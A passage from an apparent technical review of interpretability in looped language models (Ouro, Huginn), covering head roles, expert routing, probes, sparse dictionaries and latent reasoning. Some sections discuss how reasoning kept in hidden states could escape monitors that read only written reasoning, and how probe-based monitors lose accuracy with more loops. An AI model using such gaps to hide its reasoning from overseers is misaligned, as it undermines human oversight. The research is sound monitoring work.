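Stages can develop within each loop without a loss like Ouro's, which is applied at the end of every loop and might push each one to act like a complete model. They appeared in small models that Blayney and colleagues trained with a loss only after the last iteration. These models matched an ordinary model most closely when they had a prelude and a coda but no input injection. With injection, the last iteration matched better and the earlier ones worse.

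Huginn shows no such match. The researchers attribute this to its normalisation, which rescales the residual stream at every layer and so prevents massive activations. These are a few extremely large values in the state. In ordinary models, they lead many heads to put most of their attention on the first token, which lowers the mixing score in those heads' layers.

They tested this explanation on the retrofitted Llama by switching off the MLP that produces its massive activations, and the usual stages disappeared. This suggests that the stages depend on these activations. It is weaker evidence about Huginn, which also differs in having only four core layers.

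The content of the states can change while the mixing score stays constant. Huginn's layers soon show a stable attention profile, but linear probes for answers to science questions keep improving for about ten iterations. The score doesn't measure which tokens the layers attend to or what information they take from those tokens.

### Do attention heads keep their roles?

Each layer has several attention heads, which attend to earlier tokens independently of one another. In ordinary models, researchers often classify heads by what they do, for example attending to the previous token. In a looped model, the same head could do different jobs in different iterations.

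Olszowiec and colleagues tested whether attention heads keep their roles across iterations in all eight of their models, using the last layer of the looped block. They described each head at each iteration with eight statistics, such as how much it attends to the first, previous and current tokens, and how far back it attends on average. They then computed a movement ratio, which compares how much one head changes across iterations with how much different heads differ from each other. A ratio near 0 means that the head keeps its role, and a ratio near 1 means that it differs from itself across iterations about as much as it differs from other heads.

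The ratios ranged from 0.02 in the retrofitted OLMo-2 to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. Much of the change in Ouro was shared by all heads, and subtracting this shared change lowered the ratio for Ouro-1.4B to 0.24. Most of it occurred between the first two iterations, when almost all heads in the layer began to attend strongly to the first token. The heads also changed most when the hidden state changed most. In Ouro and LoopUS, the change that remained after the subtraction was nearly the same on every prompt, so it could be described once per iteration.

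Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that attention heads do not switch roles in any of the models, but they examined only one layer per model, out of 48 in Ouro-2.6B. Their eight statistics overlap so much that they amount to about two independent measurements. The statistics describe where a head attends by position, so they could stay the same even if the head shifted its attention from one fact to another at a similar distance.

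Another of their experiments shows such a change in content. They gave the models passages that state the answer to a question and measured how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to the answer, again in the last looped layer. Across iterations, this attention rose in Ouro-1.4B from 0.12 to about twice the level of evenly spread attention. In Huginn it rose from 0.43 to about the same level, while in LoopUS it fell to 0.01. The same layer can therefore attend strongly to the answer at one iteration and weakly at another, even if its heads keep their general roles.

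Blayney and colleagues provide some evidence about the other layers. They compared attention patterns between all pairs of virtual layers over eight iterations and found that each layer's pattern was most similar to its own at other iterations, even in Ouro-1.4B. The comparison averages over heads, so it could miss a few heads whose roles change.

### A vision model in which the same parts change roles

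In looped vision transformers, the same weights can do different jobs on different iterations. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) replaced the 12 layers of an image classifier with one layer that runs 12 times. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 78.9% to 77.9%, although the model had a tenth of the parameters.

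The same attention heads behaved differently at different steps. The strongest attention fell on the object in the picture most often around the middle of the run and less often later, while classification accuracy kept rising. Images generated to strongly activate particular neurons showed simple textures at early steps, and the same neurons responded to more structured patterns at later steps.

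To see which parts of a weight matrix matter at each step, Byra and colleagues split the matrix W into simple components and measured how sensitive the classification loss is to each one:

W = Σ σ(i) u(i) v(i)ᵀ, I(t,i) = E[ |σ(i) u(i)ᵀ G(t) v(i)| ].

Here u(i) and v(i) are the output and input directions of component i, σ(i) is its strength, and G(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the copy of W used at step t. I(t,i) is the importance of component i at step t. The important components stayed fairly constant for the tokens that represent parts of the image, but changed much more for the token that collects information for classification, with a marked reorganisation in the MLP's input matrix around steps 8 and 9.

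The vision model has a greater need to reuse its parts in this way because its single layer does the work of the whole network, whereas Ouro can divide the work among 24 or 48 layers within each loop. The tests also differ, since an object's location in a picture is closer to content than the position statistics used for language models. Applying the importance measure to Ouro or Huginn would show whether their shared weights also change function in ways that attention statistics miss.

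### Expert routing in looped mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router chooses which feed-forward networks, or experts, process each token. When such a model loops, the same layer can use different experts, and therefore different weights, at each iteration.

*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (Lee, Biloki and colleagues, 2026) followed individual tokens through a model with eight layers that run twice. At each layer, the router chooses two of eight experts for each token. In seven of the layers, 25–53% of tokens were sent to entirely different experts on the second pass, and 4–14% were sent to the same pair. In the remaining layer, layer 7, 37% of tokens were sent to the same pair and 3% to entirely different experts.

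Two pairs drawn independently at random from eight experts would have no expert in common 54% of the time and be identical 4% of the time. At the extremes of these ranges, the second pass therefore shares hardly more experts with the first than it would by chance. The test of attention heads draws conclusions about a whole block from one layer, and the contrast with layer 7 shows that this is risky.

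He et al. seem to report the opposite. In a model with nine loops, routers shared between the loops chose nearly the same experts each time, which they call "expert selection collapse". But they measure the share of all tokens that each expert receives, and this stays the same if two tokens swap experts between loops. Many routers are also trained to spread tokens evenly, which makes the shares similar across loops even if individual tokens change experts.

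In *DuoMI*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between overall expert use and the experts chosen for individual tokens. They also see too much variation as a problem, because it limits how far the passes reuse the same experts. Their training method encourages each token to keep some experts and change others between passes, and raised the average score on 15 tasks from 50.1% to 51.8%.

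*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) also counts the distinct experts that each token reaches over all iterations. For a fixed number of iterations, this count rises with the number of experts. Even random routing would produce some increase, because random choices from a larger set overlap less.

In a model that predicts clicks on online products, *LoopCTR* (2026) found that two of the four attention experts received 87% of the assignments at the first iteration, but by the third, all four received between about 22% and 28% each. At least 30% of the assignments must therefore have changed between these iterations.

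Routing differs between iterations, at least in some models and during the first few passes. In these models, the layer number and iteration aren't enough to identify the weights that processed a token, so a researcher also has to record which experts the router selected. If the state later converges, the router receives the same input on each pass, so its selections should stop changing too.

### What this means for circuit analysis

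A circuit is a group of heads and neurons that together carry out an identifiable task. In a converging model, such as Huginn or the retrofitted Llama, a researcher can analyse a circuit at one late iteration and expect it to work the same way at the following ones. The early iterations need separate analysis because the state is still changing. In Ouro-1.4B, each of the four loops needs its own check, though their similar attention patterns are a good starting point.

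A state can stay constant even though each iteration replaces much of it. In the one-number loop with ρ = 0.52, each iteration discards 48% of the old state and adds b. At the fixed point, 48% of the state therefore comes from the latest iteration and 96% from the last five. Over 32 iterations, the loop adds b 32 times, but the final state is only about 2.1b. In a model that discounts its old state like this, adding up everything a layer has written would greatly overstate its contribution to the final state.

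Whether a circuit found within the trained depth works the same way in later loops depends on whether the model's stages remain stable. Blayney and colleagues found that the retrofitted Llama repeats the same mixing stages however long it runs, while Ouro's stages drift from their trained form. Their small models showed both patterns, with constant stages at ρ = 0.25 and drifting stages at ρ = 1. A circuit found in Ouro's first four loops may therefore work differently in later ones. Ouro's developers had already found that its performance declines beyond four loops, whereas Huginn's stays level or improves.

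Once a state has reached its fixed point, further iterations don't change it, so running a converging model for longer can help only through tokens whose states are still changing. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether convergence helps or limits a model's reasoning.

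## Can one probe or sparse dictionary serve every iteration?

A researcher probing Huginn's third core layer can fit one probe for all 32 iterations or a separate one for each. The same choice arises for sparse dictionaries, which take far more work to train and interpret. A shared probe or dictionary takes less work and makes iterations easy to compare, but it relies on a direction having the same meaning each time the layer runs.

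### Four ways to fit a tool

Let h(l,t) be the state after physical layer l at iteration t. Three of the options differ only in which of a probe's weights may change with t:

- a separate probe for each virtual layer: y = W(l,t) h(l,t) + b(l,t)
- one probe per physical layer, fitted to states from all iterations: y = W(l) h(l,t) + b(l)
- one probe per physical layer that also receives the iteration number: y = W(l) h(l,t) + b(l,t)

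Giving a linear probe the iteration number only adds a different constant at each iteration. This corrects for a shift in the average state but can't change the direction that the probe reads. If the probe compares several candidate answers at the same iteration, the constant cancels. A sparse dictionary with a separate offset for each iteration but one set of directions can likewise correct for a shift in the average state but can't change the directions it uses.

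The fourth option is to train one tool on several iterations together. Jan Kirin does this with some of the probes in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, joining Ouro's states from three layers and all four loops into one vector of 3 × 4 × 2,048 = 24,576 numbers. For dictionaries, the closest existing design is the crosscoder, which *fmxcoders* (2026) defines for the layers of an ordinary model. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder, but all layers share one list of features. With iterations in place of layers, the equations become

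a = ReLU(Σ V(t) h(t) + c), h(t) ≈ b(t) + Σ a(i) d(i,t),

where the first sum runs over iterations and the second over features. Feature i can point in a different direction d(i,t) at each iteration, so a crosscoder can follow a concept whose direction rotates.

A crosscoder can't easily show when a concept appears, though. Each feature has only one coefficient a(i) per token for the whole run, so its relative strength at different iterations is the same on every prompt. If Italy appears in loop 2 on one prompt and in loop 3 on another, the crosscoder needs two features for it. The coefficient also depends on all the iterations, so what the model computes in loop 4 can affect the features a researcher reads at loop 1. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) distinguishes this acausal design from causal crosscoders, which predict later layers from earlier ones.

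A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input (*CLT-Forge*, 2026). In a looped model, layer l's MLP is the same function at every iteration and only its inputs change. The case for sharing one dictionary across iterations is therefore stronger for a transcoder than for a sparse autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the states themselves. A shared transcoder would still need training inputs from every iteration, because it could match the MLP on inputs from one iteration and fail on inputs from another.

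### What the choices cost

Training one dictionary per physical layer requires 48 dictionaries for Ouro-2.6B and 4 for Huginn's core. Training one per virtual layer requires 192 for Ouro-2.6B and 128 for Huginn's core over 32 iterations. If each dictionary has 16 features for every coordinate of the state, a dictionary for Ouro has 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 features and about 134 million weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Huginn's state is wider, so each of its dictionaries has 84,480 features and 892 million weights.

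| Choice | Dictionaries | Total weights | Features to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, one per physical layer | 48 | 6.4 billion | 1.6 million |
| Ouro-2.6B, one per virtual layer | 192 | 26 billion | 6.3 million |
| Huginn's core, one per physical layer | 4 | 3.6 billion | 0.3 million |
| Huginn's core, one per virtual layer | 128 | 114 billion | 10.8 million |

The 128 dictionaries for Huginn would have more than 30 times as many weights as the model, and none of them would cover iteration 33. If the state has settled by then, the dictionaries for iteration 32 should still work, but then many of the others would probably be unnecessary.

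A crosscoder over Ouro's four loops reduces the number of features to name from 6.3 million to 1.6 million, but it doesn't save any weights, since it has an encoder and a decoder for each loop. A cross-layer transcoder, which lets features from each layer contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, would be much larger. It would need 192 × 193 / 2 = 18,528 decoder matrices if Ouro's virtual layers were treated as separate layers.

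Researchers can also reduce the work by measuring at fewer places. *The Ignition Index* (2026) treats each of Huginn's iterations as one "pseudo-layer", which gives 2 + 32 + 2 = 36 measuring points. This ignores differences between the four core layers, which were large under the logit lens and coda lens.

Linear probes need little storage. A yes-or-no probe on Ouro has 2,049 weights, so 192 of them have fewer than 400,000 in total. But the most accurate of the 192 will look better than it is, because its lead is partly due to chance. Researchers therefore have to choose the probe on one set of examples and report its accuracy on another.

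Pooling states from every iteration provides more training data per run, but the additional states may be nearly identical. Olszowiec and colleagues found that 98–100% of tokens settle in Huginn and the other re-read loops. If Huginn's state hardly changes after iteration 10, 22 of the 32 samples from each token are nearly identical. A dictionary trained on all of them would mostly learn to reconstruct the settled state and might do badly on the first few iterations, when the model is still changing its prediction. Sampling the early iterations more often would correct this.

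### What pooling and separate training can hide

Suppose a property lies along one direction at iteration 1 and a perpendicular direction at iteration 2. A linear probe trained on both iterations together will learn a direction halfway between them, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. With equal noise in all directions, this pooled probe captures 71% of the signal that separate probes would. If the two directions are opposite, they cancel, and the pooled probe fails even though a separate probe would work at each iteration.

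Pooled dictionaries have room for both directions, so they may list the same concept twice, once for each iteration. A single direction with two meanings is more misleading. Suppose one direction marks the word "boot" in Ouro's first loop and the concept of Italy in its third. The dictionary would represent both with one feature, and a researcher who named it after the texts with the highest activations might choose a name that fits only one loop. Sorting those texts by iteration before naming the feature would reveal the difference.

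Training a separate dictionary for each iteration can make a stable feature look new every time, because training doesn't always find the same features twice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random seeds. On average, two of them shared between 6% and 74% of their features, depending on the setting. Autoencoders that perform similarly may still learn different features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

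If dictionaries for loops 2 and 3 share only 30% of their features, that may not be evidence that the loops differ. A researcher first has to train two dictionaries on loop 2 and measure how many features they share. The 30% result would suggest a difference between the loops only if the two loop 2 dictionaries share well over 30%.

Some indirect evidence supports pooling data across passes. *Loop-μP* (2026) compares the changes that successive passes make to the residual stream in language models that run a block of 12 to 48 layers eight times. After training, the changes from any two passes were positively correlated, except in pairs that included the last pass. In an ordinary 48-layer model, layers' changes were less similar the farther apart the layers were. The passes of a looped model thus tend to change the residual stream in related directions, although the last pass may need its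 own probe or dictionary. In ordinary models, *Group-SAE* (2024) already trains one autoencoder for a group of layers to save compute.

### How probe accuracy changes over iterations

Blayney and colleagues chose a separate probe for every virtual layer in their test on ARC-Easy, the school science questions. Each probe gives every answer option a score, based on the state averaged over all tokens:

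score(option) = w · normalise(mean state) + b.

Training sets w and b, and the probe then picks the option with the highest score on new questions.

In Huginn, probe accuracy rose steeply over about ten iterations and then levelled off. Each virtual layer had a probe fitted to its own states, so the low early accuracy can't come from applying a probe at the wrong iteration. The right answer is easier to identify with a linear map from the later states. Each probe's input was an average over tokens, so the rise could be due to information about the answer spreading to more tokens rather than any one token's state containing more of it.

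The experiment doesn't show whether one probe would work at every iteration, because probes with different directions can have similar accuracies. One could test this without training new probes by applying each iteration's probe to the states from every other iteration at the same core layer and measuring its accuracy.

### Moving a probe between Ouro's loops

Kirin made this kind of comparison on a version of Ouro-2.6B with additional reasoning training. The probe compares two candidate answers, A and B, to the same question:

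s(A,B) = w · (h(A) − h(B)),

where h is the state averaged over tokens. A positive score means that the probe prefers A. The data contain 8,592 candidates from mathematics, coding, logic, general reasoning and alignment, and no question appears in both the training and the test set.

At layer 8, a probe trained on loop 1 chose the best candidate in 40% of cases, compared with 28% by chance. Probes trained on loops 2 and 3 reached 56% and 63%. When Kirin moved probes between loops, those from loops 2 and 3 worked on loop 4 without measurable loss, but those from loop 1 lost 11 to 21 percentage points. In the other direction, a probe trained on loop 4 read loop 1 almost as well as loop 1's own probe did, within 2 points at layers 16 and 24 and 5 points lower at layer 8. This is evidence against loop 1 representing quality along a different direction, which the losses of loop 1's probes might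 otherwise suggest.

If two loops used unrelated directions, a probe trained on either one would fail on the other. Kirin therefore proposes that the direction is largely the same and that the signal is weaker in loop 1. A weaker signal makes the direction harder to estimate. If the signal is half as strong and the noise stays the same, the relative error doubles. In practice, it is better to train such a probe on a later loop, or on all loops together, and then apply it to the first.

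The result is the most direct evidence that loops can share a probe, but subtracting h(B) from h(A) makes the test easier by removing anything that a loop adds to all answers, such as a shift in the average state. A monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score would have to handle that shift, and might need a separate threshold for each loop. The test also covers only one property in one family of models. Many of the wrong candidates in coding and mathematics are deliberately corrupted copies of correct answers, so the probe may partly detect the corruption. Kirin reports that errors in the data splits and the order of candidates inflated earlier results, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

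### The gap between probes and the model's own judgement

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, asked whether additional loops help Ouro to say what a probe can already read from its states. They ran both sizes of Ouro, with and without reasoning training, for one to eight loops. In one task the models had to judge whether a reply was safe, and in the other whether a solution to a math problem was correct. The researchers measured

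gap = accuracy of a linear probe − accuracy of the model's stated judgement.

The probes were trained on states from 80% of the way through the layers, using 16,000 labelled examples for each task, half from each class.

With more loops, the stated judgements tended to improve and the probes slowly got worse, so the gap between them narrowed. Chen and colleagues conclude that looping may partly degrade the information in the model's states. The probes' decline would matter for oversight, because a monitor that relies on probes would become less accurate as the model computed for longer.

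A drop in a linear probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the model may have stored it in a form that a linear map can't read. Loops 5 to 8 are also beyond Ouro's training depth, where its performance declines anyway, and the published curves come without numbers to show how much of the drop occurs in the first four loops. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's reflects more than information the model holds but doesn't express, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples while the model received only a prompt. In the math task, the probe and the model both judged solutions written by a much larger Qwen model, so the experiment measures Ouro's judgement of another model's work.

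Question difficulty can also give a probe an advantage. When Kirin tried to predict whether Ouro's reasoning would end in a correct answer, a probe on the first 48 tokens scored 0.758 and the model's token confidence scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. On a second set of questions, confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. Chen and colleagues limited this advantage in the math task by using only problems that the Qwen model solved in 40–60% of attempts.

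The two studies seem to disagree about whether looping makes states easier to probe. Running Ouro for fewer loops can't explain the difference, since the state after loop 2 should be the same whether or not the model continues. The choice of layer might explain it. Kirin found the large improvement at layer 8, near the start of the block, where the first loop has done little computation but later loops start from the results of earlier ones. If "80% depth" means 80% of the block, Chen and colleagues probed near layer 38, where even the first loop has done most of its computation. But if they counted virtual layers, 80% of a four-loop run is near layer 10 of the fourth loop, and 80% of an eight-loop run is near layer 19 of the seventh. The decline would then reflect a change of layer as well as the effect of looping.

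### The concept inventory

Searches of the preprint literature found no sparse autoencoder, transcoder or crosscoder trained on a looped language model, so the arguments about pooled and separate dictionaries are untested. The closest evidence is a concept inventory that Wang and Reid built from Jacobian-lens directions, following a method in Gurnee's original study.

The inventory resembles a sparse dictionary, but nobody trains its directions. Each vocabulary token τ supplies one, calculated from the lens map J for that virtual layer and the token's row u(τ) in the output matrix:

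a(τ) = Jᵀu(τ) / ‖Jᵀu(τ)‖.

The software then rebuilds a state h step by step:

1. It starts with the whole state as the remainder.
2. It selects the token direction with the largest positive inner product with the remainder.
3. It recalculates the coefficients of all selected directions, allowing none to be negative, and subtracts their sum from h to get a new remainder.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has 50 directions or no direction fits.

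Wang and Reid counted how often the words they tracked were present across all token positions. A token counts as present if it is among the first 25 selected and its coefficient is at least 5% of the state's length.

For the prompt about the largest land animal, the count was 5 in Huginn's first iteration, between 31 and 44 in each of eleven consecutive iterations in the middle of the run, with no upward trend, and 92 in the coda. In Ouro, the counts instead rose and fell within each loop. In the fourth loop, for instance, layers 24 to 40 averaged 22.3 and the other layers averaged 16.6.

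Huginn's count looks flat only with the evenly spaced lenses that Wang and Reid added later. With their original four lenses, concepts had seemed to accumulate through the run. A simpler measure counts the top eight tokens that the lens decodes at each position. By that measure, the extra lenses raised the total on this prompt from 638 to 1,622.

A trained dictionary could produce the same illusion. If it fits late iterations better than early ones, it will yield more recognisable features in the late ones, and the model will appear to accumulate concepts. Feature counts are therefore comparable only between iterations that the dictionary reconstructs about equally well.

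A flat count doesn't prove that the same concepts are present throughout, since new ones could replace old ones at the same rate. The count also comes from only one prompt. The choice of method matters too, since at a typical position the inventory and the top-eight readout shared only 7–24% of their combined tokens.

With 50 directions, the inventory accounted for only 21.5% of the variance in Ouro's states, 10.2% in Huginn's and 4.3% in Qwen3.6-27B's. The answers still depend heavily on this small part. When Wang and Reid removed the ten directions that best reconstructed each state, at all the places where they normally intervene, Huginn kept 1 of 28 correct answers and Ouro kept none of 42. When they removed ten random token directions instead, Huginn kept 26 and Ouro kept 37. A learned dictionary might explain more of the remaining variance, including concepts that don't correspond to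 any single token.

Huginn's fitted maps are nearly identical at equal distances from their targets, so the token directions must also be similar across those iterations. Using one inventory per core layer is therefore plausible for the settled part of Huginn's run. This similarity doesn't imply that a learned dictionary would transfer, because about 90% of the variance lies outside the inventory.

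### A test that would decide the matter

The most informative experiment would train dictionaries at single iterations and evaluate each of them at the others. If D(s) is a dictionary trained at iteration s, its error at iteration t is

E(s,t) = mean ‖h(t) − D(s)(h(t))‖² / mean ‖h(t) − h̄(t)‖²,

where h̄(t) is the average state at iteration t. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The cost of sharing is E(s,t) − E(t,t). Four dictionaries per layer would fill the complete table for Ouro's four loops. Repeating the training with several seeds would show which differences exceed ordinary variation, and a pooled dictionary of the same size would show whether training on all loops removes the cost.

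A direction can be present at two iterations and have different effects, so the test needs to measure more than reconstruction. Its second half would remove one feature at a time and record how the output logits change. The removals being compared need to be equally far from the output, or later iterations may undo one but not the other. In both Huginn and Ouro, a researcher can ensure this by stopping the run directly after the iteration under study. If a feature has the same role at iterations 5 and 12, removing it at the last iteration of a 5-iteration run and of a 12-iteration run should change the logits in a similar way.

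| Reconstruction at other iterations | Effect of removing a feature | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| about as good | similar | one dictionary per physical layer |
| about as good | different | one dictionary, with features named separately for each iteration |
| good only after correcting the average state | similar | one dictionary with an offset for each iteration |
| poor even after the correction | can't be compared directly | a crosscoder or separate dictionaries |

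The same test can be run on probes, with accuracy in place of reconstruction error. *Inside the Loop* (2026), which studies small looped transformers trained to follow a chain of links through a permutation, uses a control that would help here. It subtracts the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels, which removes the accuracy a probe could achieve without real information. The study also replaces states after a chosen iteration with those from a prompt that starts at a different link, to check whether the model relies on what the probe reads.

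How much a test of a shared dictionary shows depends largely on which iterations it covers. A dictionary trained at Huginn's iteration 20 will almost certainly work at iteration 30, because most states hardly change between the two. Harder cases are the first ten iterations, the rare tokens whose states never settle, and the four loops of Ouro-1.4B. If the dictionary also worked there, that would be much stronger evidence that one is enough.

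## Do the iterations contain readable steps of reasoning?

A model that works out 2 * 3 + 1 step by step finds 6 before 7. If a looped transformer does this in its hidden states, without writing out the steps, it has a latent chain of thought. This requires that the intermediate result become readable before the final answer and that the model use that result to produce the answer.

A chain of reasoning in the hidden states would escape a monitor that reads only written reasoning. Olszowiec and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues for this risk. A monitor could follow the reasoning in the hidden states if the iterations contain readable steps, but a better lens won't reveal such steps if the model reaches its answers in some other way.

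### Sequential steps, parallel computation and refinement

Suppose a problem consists of eight operations in a row. A sequential model finds the result after one operation, then after two, and so on. A parallel model can combine neighbouring operations into pairs, the pairs into fours and the fours into the whole, which takes three rounds. Most of its intermediate results cover stretches that start partway through, such as operations 5 to 8, so a researcher who looks only for running results would miss them. A model that refines its answer starts with a rough guess at the final result and improves it, and needn't represent any intermediate results.

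In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang and colleagues tell these apart by varying the number of operations, n, and recording the iteration after which the decoded output stops changing. If this iteration count grows in proportion to n, the computation is sequential. If it grows with the logarithm of n, the computation is parallel, and if it doesn't grow at all, the model is refining a guess or taking a shortcut. They checked the measure on models that received one new input token per iteration, which forces them to work sequentially, and it grew by exactly one iteration per token.

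Another way to check is to replace a state partway through the run. For example, a model solving 2 * 3 + 1 can be given the state from the same point in its run on 2 * 2 + 4. If that state holds the intermediate result 4, and the model then applies the last operation of its original problem, + 1, it will answer 5, which is wrong for both problems. If the state already holds a guess at the final answer, the model is more likely to answer 8.

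### Huginn on short arithmetic

Lu and colleagues looked for reasoning steps in Huginn using their three-number arithmetic questions, only 19% of which it answers correctly. They kept 67 questions that Huginn got right and that had different single digits as their intermediate and final results. They tracked the rank of each digit over 16 iterations, using the logit lens after the third core layer and the coda lens after the fourth.

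The digits for the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in the early iterations, with the final result ahead. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should have risen first. Around iteration 6, the intermediate result overtook the final one in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that Huginn may be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they didn't test this.

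The curves are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which Huginn spends several iterations on the intermediate result before starting on the answer. They are only weak evidence against latent steps in general. The only comparison token was "the", but all digits should rise once Huginn's internal state indicates that the answer is a number, so a digit from outside the question would have been a better baseline. Each lens also gave only one reading per iteration, so if Huginn carried out both operations within one iteration, the two results would appear together.

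Lu and colleagues decoded only the last token of the prompt, but Huginn might store an intermediate result at an earlier token, such as a closing bracket, and fetch it through attention. They also didn't change any states, so finding an intermediate result wouldn't have shown that Huginn used it. They say that a latent chain of thought may be too subtle or distributed for their tools to detect, and they propose activation patching as a next step.

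Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.11% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems with 4 iterations and 4.93% with 32, a gain of only 24 correct answers. It did no better with up to 256 iterations. When it wrote out its reasoning, it solved 24.87% or 38.13%, depending on how strictly the answer had to match. Huginn's loop clearly doesn't replace written reasoning. But low accuracy doesn't show that the iterations contain no reasoning steps, because a model that could do two steps internally would still fail most problems that need five.

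Higher accuracy with more loops doesn't show that the model is reasoning in steps. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested Ouro-1.4B on 200 GSM8K problems without written reasoning. It solved 6.5% after one loop, 20% after two and 23% after four. Most of the gain came in the second loop, which also improves Ouro's results on tests that involve no arithmetic. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy rises from 55.2% to 71.2%. A general improvement in prediction could therefore explain much of the gain in math.

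For most tokens, the iterations are better described as refining a prediction than as steps of reasoning. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in six of their eight models, 76–89% of the tokens in an answer already had their final top prediction after the first iteration. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) reports that looped models predict over 73% of next tokens correctly at the first iteration, and interprets later iterations as refining that prediction. But most tokens in ordinary text don't need several steps of reasoning, so these averages are little help in understanding the few that do. Von Busch saw answers in Huginn change from wrong to right, but refinement would also explain those changes, so they are only weak evidence for steps.

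### Riddles and arithmetic in Ouro

Wang and Reid found more promising examples in Ouro-2.6B. They decoded the middle layers of each loop with the Jacobian lens and the end of each loop with the logit lens.

| Prompt | What the lenses decode |
|---|---|
| The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands | "Paris" is the top token at the end of loop 1 and stays there |
| The currency of the country shaped like a boot | "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the middle of loop 1, "Italy" from loop 2 on |
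| 47 + 38 | "eighty" at loop ends from loop 2 on, but the answer settles in the middle layers only in loop 4 |

The boot riddle, the prompt from the Italy test, comes closest to a latent chain of thought, because a person would also have to identify the unnamed country before naming its currency. But Wang and Reid report only when "Italy" appears, not when the currency does, so the example doesn't show that "Italy" came first. The addition is harder to interpret. "Eighty" is part of the answer, 85, rather than an intermediate result in the usual sense, which is consistent with the model refining a rough estimate.

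A related riddle asks which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answers the Italian lira. In Wang and Reid's concept inventory, "euro", a tempting wrong answer, peaked at a count of 259 in the second loop and then fell to 188, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the loops. This trend held under all twelve settings they tried, so it doesn't depend on one choice of threshold.

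Huginn got the same riddle wrong, answering that the currency was the euro instead of the lira. In the inventory, words for Italy and its currency appeared only 5 times across all 67 layers that the lens covers, so Huginn may have missed the lira because it didn't identify the country.

All of this evidence comes from four prompts that Wang and Reid chose as illustrations, two of them about the same country. Nobody has reported how often such sequences occur over a large set of questions. Wang and Reid have broader evidence that Ouro uses intermediate concepts. On other prompts, they replaced the concept that led to the answer with a different one in all the later loops, and the answer changed to match in 38% of trials. The same kind of replacement worked in 13% of trials in Huginn. These trials show that the concepts can affect the answer, but not that the model works through them in order.

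### Telling a computed value from a copied one

Shalev Merin's main experiments show that calculated values are hard to find with a probe. In one test, he wrote ten versions of each math problem that differed in a single digit, and looked for that digit at the last token of the prompt. A probe trained on ordinary states from Ouro-1.4B identified it in only 15–23% of cases, where chance is 10%. When he first subtracted the average state of the ten versions, which removes what they have in common, a probe identified the digit in 92–97% of cases. The ordinary states also contained the digit, but differences between the problems obscured it. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that an intermediate result is missing.

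A successful probe is also ambiguous. The same method found the last digit of a number in an irrelevant sentence about park benches, and when the sentence gave the benches a colour, it found the colour in at least 99% of cases. If the state contains copies of all the numbers in a problem, a probe may learn to compute their sum even if the model never did.

Even when a model has computed a value, it may not use that value at the place where a researcher finds it. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. From layer 12 on, he could read the country at the last token of the prompt in 92–100% of cases. Yet replacing the whole state at that token, at any tested layer up to layer 20, didn't change the answer. When he replaced the state at the city's name in an early layer with that of a city in another country, the answer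 changed to that country's capital in 82–84% of cases. The model used the country at the city's name, and the readable trace at the last token was a by-product.

He then looked for an unwritten intermediate result in Ouro-1.4B, using word problems with the answer a + b − c. For example, Maya has a stickers, receives b more and uses c of them. In a matching set of problems, someone takes b stickers from her instead. If Ouro computes the first step, its state should follow a + b in the first set and a − b in the second. He removed the variation in the state that copies of the numbers and the answer could explain, then measured how much of the rest a + b and a − b each accounted for.

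| Problems | Explained by a + b | Explained by a − b |
|---|---|---|
| b added | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| b taken away | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The state does follow the operation, but only marginally, and he found this only after Ouro had begun to write the answer. The state would also look the same if Ouro had found the answer directly and then combined it with c, since a + b equals the answer plus c. The test was inconclusive at the end of the sentence that gives b, where a running total would be useful, and replacing the whole state there left the answer unchanged.

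To check whether Ouro uses the value, he replaced the part of the state that represents a + b with the corresponding part from another problem. The written digit changed to match in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement of the same kind. He calls the question unresolved. The experiments are all by this one researcher, who registered most of them in advance and reports where his early tests failed, including a version of the comparison between a + b and a − b.

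### Small models trained on tasks with known steps

In ordinary text, nobody knows which intermediate results a model ought to compute. Researchers avoid this problem by training small models on artificial tasks in which every step has one correct result. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, used three such tasks. In the one they studied most closely, the prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to follow the relations one after another:

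e(k) = r(k) applied to e(k−1).

The models have three layers with a width of 256 and were scored only on the final entity during training. Liang and colleagues compared two designs. One feeds the embedded prompt in again at every iteration and runs for as many iterations as the prompt has tokens, while the other is a carry loop trained with a random number of iterations. The designs also differ in details such as normalisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause.

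In the design with input injection, the logit lens at the answer position decoded each entity in the right order with 100% accuracy, even on prompts of length 15, when the model had trained only on lengths up to 12. To test whether the model used these entities, the researchers replaced the state at the answer position partway through the run with the state from another prompt. The model then applied the original prompt's next relation to the inserted entity. The result belonged to neither prompt's chain, as expected if the model computes the answer sequentially rather than by refinement.

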